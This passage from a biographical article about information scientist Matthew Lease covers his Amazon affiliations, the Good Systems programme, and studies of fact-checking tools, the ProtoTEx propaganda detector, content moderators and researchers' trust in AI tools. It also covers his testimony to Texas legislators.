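Lease told Amazon about the problem. According to Lease, as reported by UT Austin News, Amazon staff said they were unlikely to break the link between worker codes and customer profiles, but would probably try to teach workers more about how their online information was connected. The link seems to have lasted for years. Robinson (2016), in *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs*, wrote that Amazon still used the same code in both places. Robinson was promoting a new feature that hid the codes from researchers, but his claim was easy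 to check.

### Research support and the Amazon Scholar post

Amazon supported Lease's work before the 2013 anonymity finding and before he took a job there in 2019. His UT Austin School of Information home page lists support from the company in March 2010 and its sponsorship of the TREC Crowdsourcing Track that August.

Lease has been an Amazon Scholar since 2019, according to Amazon Science's *Recent honors and awards for Amazon scientists*. Amazon Scholars are academics who work part-time for the company and keep their university posts. He joined the AI group of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, to work on human-in-the-loop computing and AI-assisted data annotation.

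Several of his papers since then have Amazon staff as co-authors, and Amazon lists the visible gold study among its own publications. Another, *Snapper* (Williams, Bai, Buck and colleagues, 2024), describes a tool that adjusts a box someone has drawn roughly around an object so that it fits. A third, by Rechkemmer, Williams, Lease and Li (2023), examines how long people take to mark moving vehicles in video.

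The same group's work led to US patent 12,321,385, dated 3 June 2025, for automatically identifying labels for videos in an online labelling service. Patent Leaderboard's *Matthew Alan Lease* lists five co-inventors: Alex Williams, Weifeng Chen, Patrick Haffner, Li Li and Kumar Chellapilla. All except Chen also worked on Snapper.

Lease kept writing about crowd workers while he was at Amazon. In January 2023 he and Caifan Du published *Voices of Workers: Why a Worker-Centered Approach to Crowd Work Is Challenging*, which used posts from an online forum for crowd workers.

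He also has a role in the UT Austin-Amazon Science Hub, which opened in 2023. Amazon funds the hub's research projects, doctoral fellowships and events, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon and University of Texas at Austin launch Science Hub*. The first subjects were video streaming, robotics, and search and information retrieval. The Cockrell School of Engineering's *Introducing the UT Austin-Amazon Science Hub* describes a five-year partnership, which would end in about 2028.

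Lease joined the first advisory board of the UT Austin-Amazon Science Hub, which was responsible for the hub's direction and governance. According to WNCG, a wireless research group at UT Austin, the board also included two other professors and three Amazon employees. By March 2026 the hub listed Lease as its "Last Mile Ambassador". The last mile is the final stage of a delivery, to the customer's door, whereas Lease studies search and data labelling.

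He probably still works for Amazon. His current UT Austin School of Information profile lists him as an Amazon Scholar, as did his Oden Institute profile in July 2026. But university profiles are often slow to record that someone has left a job, and Amazon's statements about his role there are from 2023. His home page from spring 2019 does not mention the job, but may have been written before he started.

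## Studies of people who use AI, and the leadership of Good Systems and CosmicAI

The crowd workers in Lease's experiments supplied data for AI systems. From about 2018 he also studied people who use these systems and must decide when to believe them. He began with fact-checking. Other researchers had written programs that label claims true or false but had mostly concentrated on accuracy. In lecture slides, Lease asked why anyone should trust a "black box" classifier, and whether "fact" or "fake" is all that people want to know.

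### A fact-checker that users could correct

Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018), in *Believe it or not*, tested a fact-checking website that Lease helped to build. A user enters a claim, such as "There is a case of Ebola in Kansas City", and the system works through it in stages:

1. It finds news articles about the claim.
2. It estimates from each headline whether the article supports the claim, denies it or is neutral. This is the article's "stance".
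3. It looks up the reputation of each source. A source earns a good one by supporting true claims and denying false ones in the training data.
4. It combines the stances and reputations into a verdict, such as 80 per cent likely to be true.

The page has a slider for each headline's stance and each newspaper's reputation. Users who think the program has misclassified a headline, or who distrust a newspaper, can move the slider and see how the verdict changes. The team chose simple linear models because users could understand them, although neural networks can also predict well.

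The system learned from 300 claims and 2,595 articles that journalists had labelled, and it was right on about 70 per cent of stances and the same share of verdicts. The project's demonstration page, *News Fact Checker*, lists a companion paper from 2018, *An Interpretable Joint Graphical Model for Fact-Checking from Crowds*, which added crowd judgements.

Workers on Mechanical Turk took part in three experiments, all using the same five claims. In the first, 113 people judged the claims from headlines and sources, and about half also saw the system's stances and reputations. Correct stances seemed to help people, but wrong ones misled them. The system misjudged eight of the ten headlines for a false claim that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test, because it had learned from unrelated articles to associate the words "Tiger Woods" with support.

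In the authors' statistical model, each wrong stance added 0.076 to the log-odds of a worse answer (the logarithm of the odds), and each correct one took away 0.053. For the Woods claim this gives

$$8\times 0.076-2\times 0.053=0.502,\qquad e^{0.502}\approx 1.65$$

so seeing the stances raised the odds of a worse answer by about 65 per cent. The harm from wrong stances was statistically significant (p = 0.014), while the benefit of correct ones narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.064).

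The second experiment tested the sliders in a game where 109 participants could win or lose up to 20 points per claim, depending on how confident they said they were. People with working sliders scored 1.7 points more per claim on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The sliders seemed to help on claims where the system was less accurate, and to hurt some people on claims where it was already right.

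People who moved the sliders did no better than people in the same group who left them alone. The authors suggested that trying the sliders on the first claim had taught participants to doubt the system, which is plausible but untested. Their abstract says that participants who could interact with wrong predictions often improved their performance, which somewhat overstates the evidence. In a third experiment, with 106 people, the game itself made no difference.

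Nguyen and colleagues also saw a danger that someone could use the sliders to turn down every source they disliked until the verdict suited them. *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), a later study that Lease co-authored, used eye-tracking to examine how people worked with this kind of system on claims about COVID-19.

### Good Systems

Lease's work on fact-checking became part of Good Systems, which UT Austin planned to run from 2019 to 2027. The programme aims to design AI that benefits society. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024), Good Systems defined a good system as "a socially beneficial human-AI partnership" driven by values such as trust, transparency and justice. It then had 140 active researchers from 34 disciplines. Its six core projects covered subjects including city planning, public cameras, robots and AI-assisted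 welding tools.

The UT Austin School of Information describes Good Systems as a $20 million programme. By 2024 its researchers had counted $19.5 million in external grants, gifts and awards, though it is unclear how much the two sums overlap. MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, paid for more faculty and students to join the six projects, according to Good Systems' *Fiscal Years 2022 and 2023 Biennial Report*.

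UT Austin calls Lease "a faculty founder and leader" of Good Systems, meaning that he was one of the professors who started it and that he leads one of its core projects. An Executive Team oversees the programme. Ken Fleischmann was the team's founding chair, Sharon Strover later held the post, and Sherri Greenberg held it in August 2024, according to UT Austin's *Good Systems, Great Policy* (2024).

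Lease's Good Systems project is called *Designing Responsible AI Technologies to Protect Information Integrity*. UT Austin's *Matthew A Lease* describes it as a six-year project with seven faculty members, working on explainable AI to combat disinformation. Explainable AI methods show users why a model gave its output. Good Systems announced its core projects in 2021, so a six-year project would run to the end of the programme. The programme's partners include the fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Chequeado. Microsoft Research also gave Lease $50,000 to work on using large language models to support people's decisions.

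Good Systems was still supporting Lease's research in 2026, with about a year of its planned term left. Its annual reports mostly measure activity, such as 44 publications and 27 events in fiscal year 2024. These counts don't measure whether the programme led to better AI for anyone outside the university.

### ProtoTEx

Good Systems helped fund ProtoTEx, a system that looks for propaganda in news sentences and explains its decisions with examples. Lease built it with Anubrata Das, Chitrank Gupta, Venelin Kovatchev and Junyi Jessy Li of UT Austin's linguistics department. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) suggests that highlighting a few words might be enough to explain an easy decision, such as whether a film review is positive, but that people judging propaganda might learn more from similar cases. For instance, given a sentence about a "feeding frenzy" around a politician, the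 system returned one that called an investigation a "witch hunt".

A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, like coordinates on a map, with similar sentences close together. ProtoTEx then learns 20 more points, called prototypes, which mark the centres of clusters. Nineteen are for propaganda and only one is for ordinary sentences, because ordinary sentences have little in common except that they lack propaganda.

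For a new sentence, the program measures the distance $d_j$ to each prototype, adjusts the distances to a common scale and calculates a score for each label $k$:

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_{j=1}^{20} w_{kj}\,d_j$$

During training, the program learns the weight $w_{kj}$, which determines how much distance from prototype $j$ counts for or against label $k$. The program chooses the label with the higher score, then shows the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that most influenced the decision.

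The score depends only on the distances, so the prototypes determine the answer. This is an advantage over methods that construct an explanation afterwards. But a prototype is a point on the map, and the screen shows only the sentence nearest to it. A reader may also see a different similarity from the one the model used.

ProtoTEx explained its predictions with almost no loss of accuracy. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms, averaged 0.75 over the two labels, the same as the underlying language model without prototypes.

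The authors then collected 540 responses from workers on Mechanical Turk, using 20 sentences. The model was wrong on half of them, and the authors told participants so to discourage too much trust. By selecting from the responses afterwards, they could simulate a better or worse model:

| What participants saw besides the sentence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% |
| Five random training sentences | 44% |
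| ProtoTEx's examples, model always wrong | 38% |
| Examples and prediction, model always wrong | 26% |
| Examples and prediction, model right 75% of the time | 67% |
| Examples and prediction, model always right | 84% |

A wrong model with an explanation was therefore much worse than no help, even though participants knew the model was often wrong. Assuming a straight line between 26 and 84 per cent, the help starts to outweigh the harm when the model is right about 57 per cent of the time. The published F1 scores imply that ProtoTEx was right on about 79 per cent of the full test set, so it would probably help people on average, but make them less accurate on the sentences it got wrong.

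The experiment had no group that saw the prediction without the examples, so some of the rise to 84 per cent may have come from people copying a correct answer. Examples without the prediction also improved accuracy when the model was always right, so they seem to have contributed to the rise.

In a second task, participants tried to guess the model's decision from the examples. They were right 50 per cent of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43 per cent with random ones. With ProtoTEx's examples, 8 per cent had no idea, compared with 23 per cent with random ones. That's a fairly small gain in understanding from explanations that, by construction, point to the real basis of the decision.

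### What professional fact-checkers wanted

Professional fact-checkers had adopted few of the tools that natural language processing (NLP) researchers had built for them. In *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking* (2023), Liu, Das and colleagues asked 22 fact-checkers from nine countries to help design new ones. Houjiang Liu led the study, and Lease and Min Kyung Lee were co-authors. The paper was published in a journal in 2024 and later received a best paper honourable mention at CSCW, an ACM conference on how people work together through computers.

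Each fact-checker attended a 90-minute workshop and described how they had handled real claims, including a difficult one and one whose answer had surprised them. Twenty of them returned for a two-hour session with a designer and an AI researcher. They tried eight demonstrations of language technology for tasks such as picking out checkable claims or summarising articles. Some ran on working software and others used prepared outputs, including wrong ones to show how the technology might fail. The fact-checkers then sketched tools for their own work.

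The sessions produced 11 ideas, few of which resembled the automatic true-or-false verdicts that much research had aimed to produce. Participants wanted help predicting disinformation before an event and a warning when personal bias affected their choice of claims. One wanted to know which database of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contained a number quoted in *The New York Times* and what to type to find it, but still expected to confirm the source personally. Another complained of spending "too much time writing and copying" and wanted software to draft the routine parts of a report.

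Liu and colleagues did not build the 11 tools, so they learned what fact-checkers asked for but not what would help them. They also took part in the design sessions they later analysed, which may have steered the ideas towards their existing interests. They tried to limit this by starting from problems the fact-checkers had raised. Some of the ideas, especially tools for drafting and editing reports, have become much easier to build as language models have improved.

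### Moderators and shared decisions

Content moderators have to look at disturbing material to judge it, a problem that better accuracy alone does not solve. In 2020 Das, Brandon Dang and Lease published *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, a study of interactive blurring, which hides an image and lets the moderator reveal it as needed. The aim was to reduce moderators' exposure without making their decisions slower or worse. UT Austin lists the study among the laboratory's selected research.

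In 2021 Lease, Miriah Steiger and three others reviewed the psychological well-being of commercial content moderators, covering the emotional labour of the job and ways to support them better.

Lease has also worked with Maria De-Arteaga on automated moderation, including a 2023 paper on detecting toxic language for different demographic groups. In a 2022 paper, Lease, De-Arteaga, Min Kyung Lee and others studied how people and AI can share decisions when the system receives only "bandit feedback", the result of the choice made but not of the alternatives. The paper, whose first author was Ruijiang Gao, won the best student paper award at the Conference on Information Systems and Technology.

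### CosmicAI and the think-aloud study

Lease co-directs CosmicAI, the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins. The National Science Foundation and the private Simons Foundation support the $20 million institute, which runs from 2024 to 2029. The institute develops AI for astronomy, where a tool that misstates earlier findings could misdirect a project for months.

CosmicAI and Good Systems supported a study of how researchers use AI at the start of a project. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi, Liu and Lease (2026) observed 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students. The participants' fields ranged from neuroscience to labour history, and only one participant was an astrophysicist.

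Each participant spent 60 to 90 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud as they worked. They began with an AI tool of their choice, then used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise and combine papers. Starting from a paper close to their own field, they looked for promising lines of research, found more literature and judged the summaries.

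Sanjana Gautam, the first author, said overstated claims were the biggest source of complaints, according to UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (October 2026). One participant had given up on AI tools because "the platform always gives you an answer", even when it had little to do with the question. If a tool presents every statement with the same certainty, a researcher can't tell which ones need checking.

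By the paper's count, though, 7 of the 15 researchers mentioned overconfidence, while 9 complained that they could not see where the information came from or why a tool had chosen it. The difference means little in such a small group. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the share of all researchers who would mention overconfidence could be anywhere from about 21 to 73 per cent. But they were volunteers recruited through mailing lists, personal contacts and similar channels, so the study can identify problems but can't measure how common they are.

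To cope, all 15 participants used signs of credibility such as a familiar author, a good journal or a high citation count. Eight repeatedly checked details by hand, and ten used AI only for low-stakes work. The authors likewise used AI for brainstorming, grammar and feedback, but wrote the paper by hand.

Gautam told the iSchool that researchers became more suspicious when a tool sounded more confident. This is almost the opposite of what the 2018 fact-checking experiment found, where wrong predictions misled people. One likely reason is that the researchers were working close to their own fields and could recognise a bad answer. The think-aloud study also recorded what people said about trust, not how many errors they missed.

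For the same reason, its claim that AI often adds to researchers' mental effort needs a comparison with people working without AI. Participants also said the tools helped them find relevant papers faster. Gautam preferred asking people to think aloud over giving them a survey because they describe what they are doing as they do it, but the paper acknowledges that having to explain a judgement may change it.

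### Advice to legislators and the Pentagon

The Texas Legislature invited Lease to speak on responsible AI four times in 2023 and 2024, according to his School of Information profile. On 29 April 2024 he opened the first meeting of the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) lists him as the only witness in the background session, testifying on his own behalf. A witness from the Civic AI Security Program spoke later about the dangers of AI.

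Lease recommended that developers disclose where their training data comes from, that they use good data to avoid bias, and that people oversee critical decisions. He also called for comprehensive regulation and for education to prepare workers for AI. The committee's *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* is dated 16 May 2024, less than three weeks later. UT Austin said that the report incorporated several of his recommendations. Many other people were making similar proposals that year, so it is hard to know how much difference his testimony made.

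On 27 August he testified to a Texas Senate committee and submitted written evidence. KENS 5, a San Antonio television station, reported that he told the senators it was "very hard to put guardrails around" everything harmful that AI might produce. The hearing's remit included the effect on elections, and it also covered AI-made advertising. Lease suggested requiring advertisers to disclose which content was real. His reported recommendations at the two hearings dealt with current uses of AI and did not address risks from much more advanced systems.

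Lease had also visited the Pentagon in March 2024, as one of eight academics invited to meet Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lease said that the information environment and its implications for national security were a shared priority, and that such discussions helped shape his group's research. His work on disinformation had given him a clearer connection with defence, more than a decade after his DARPA award.
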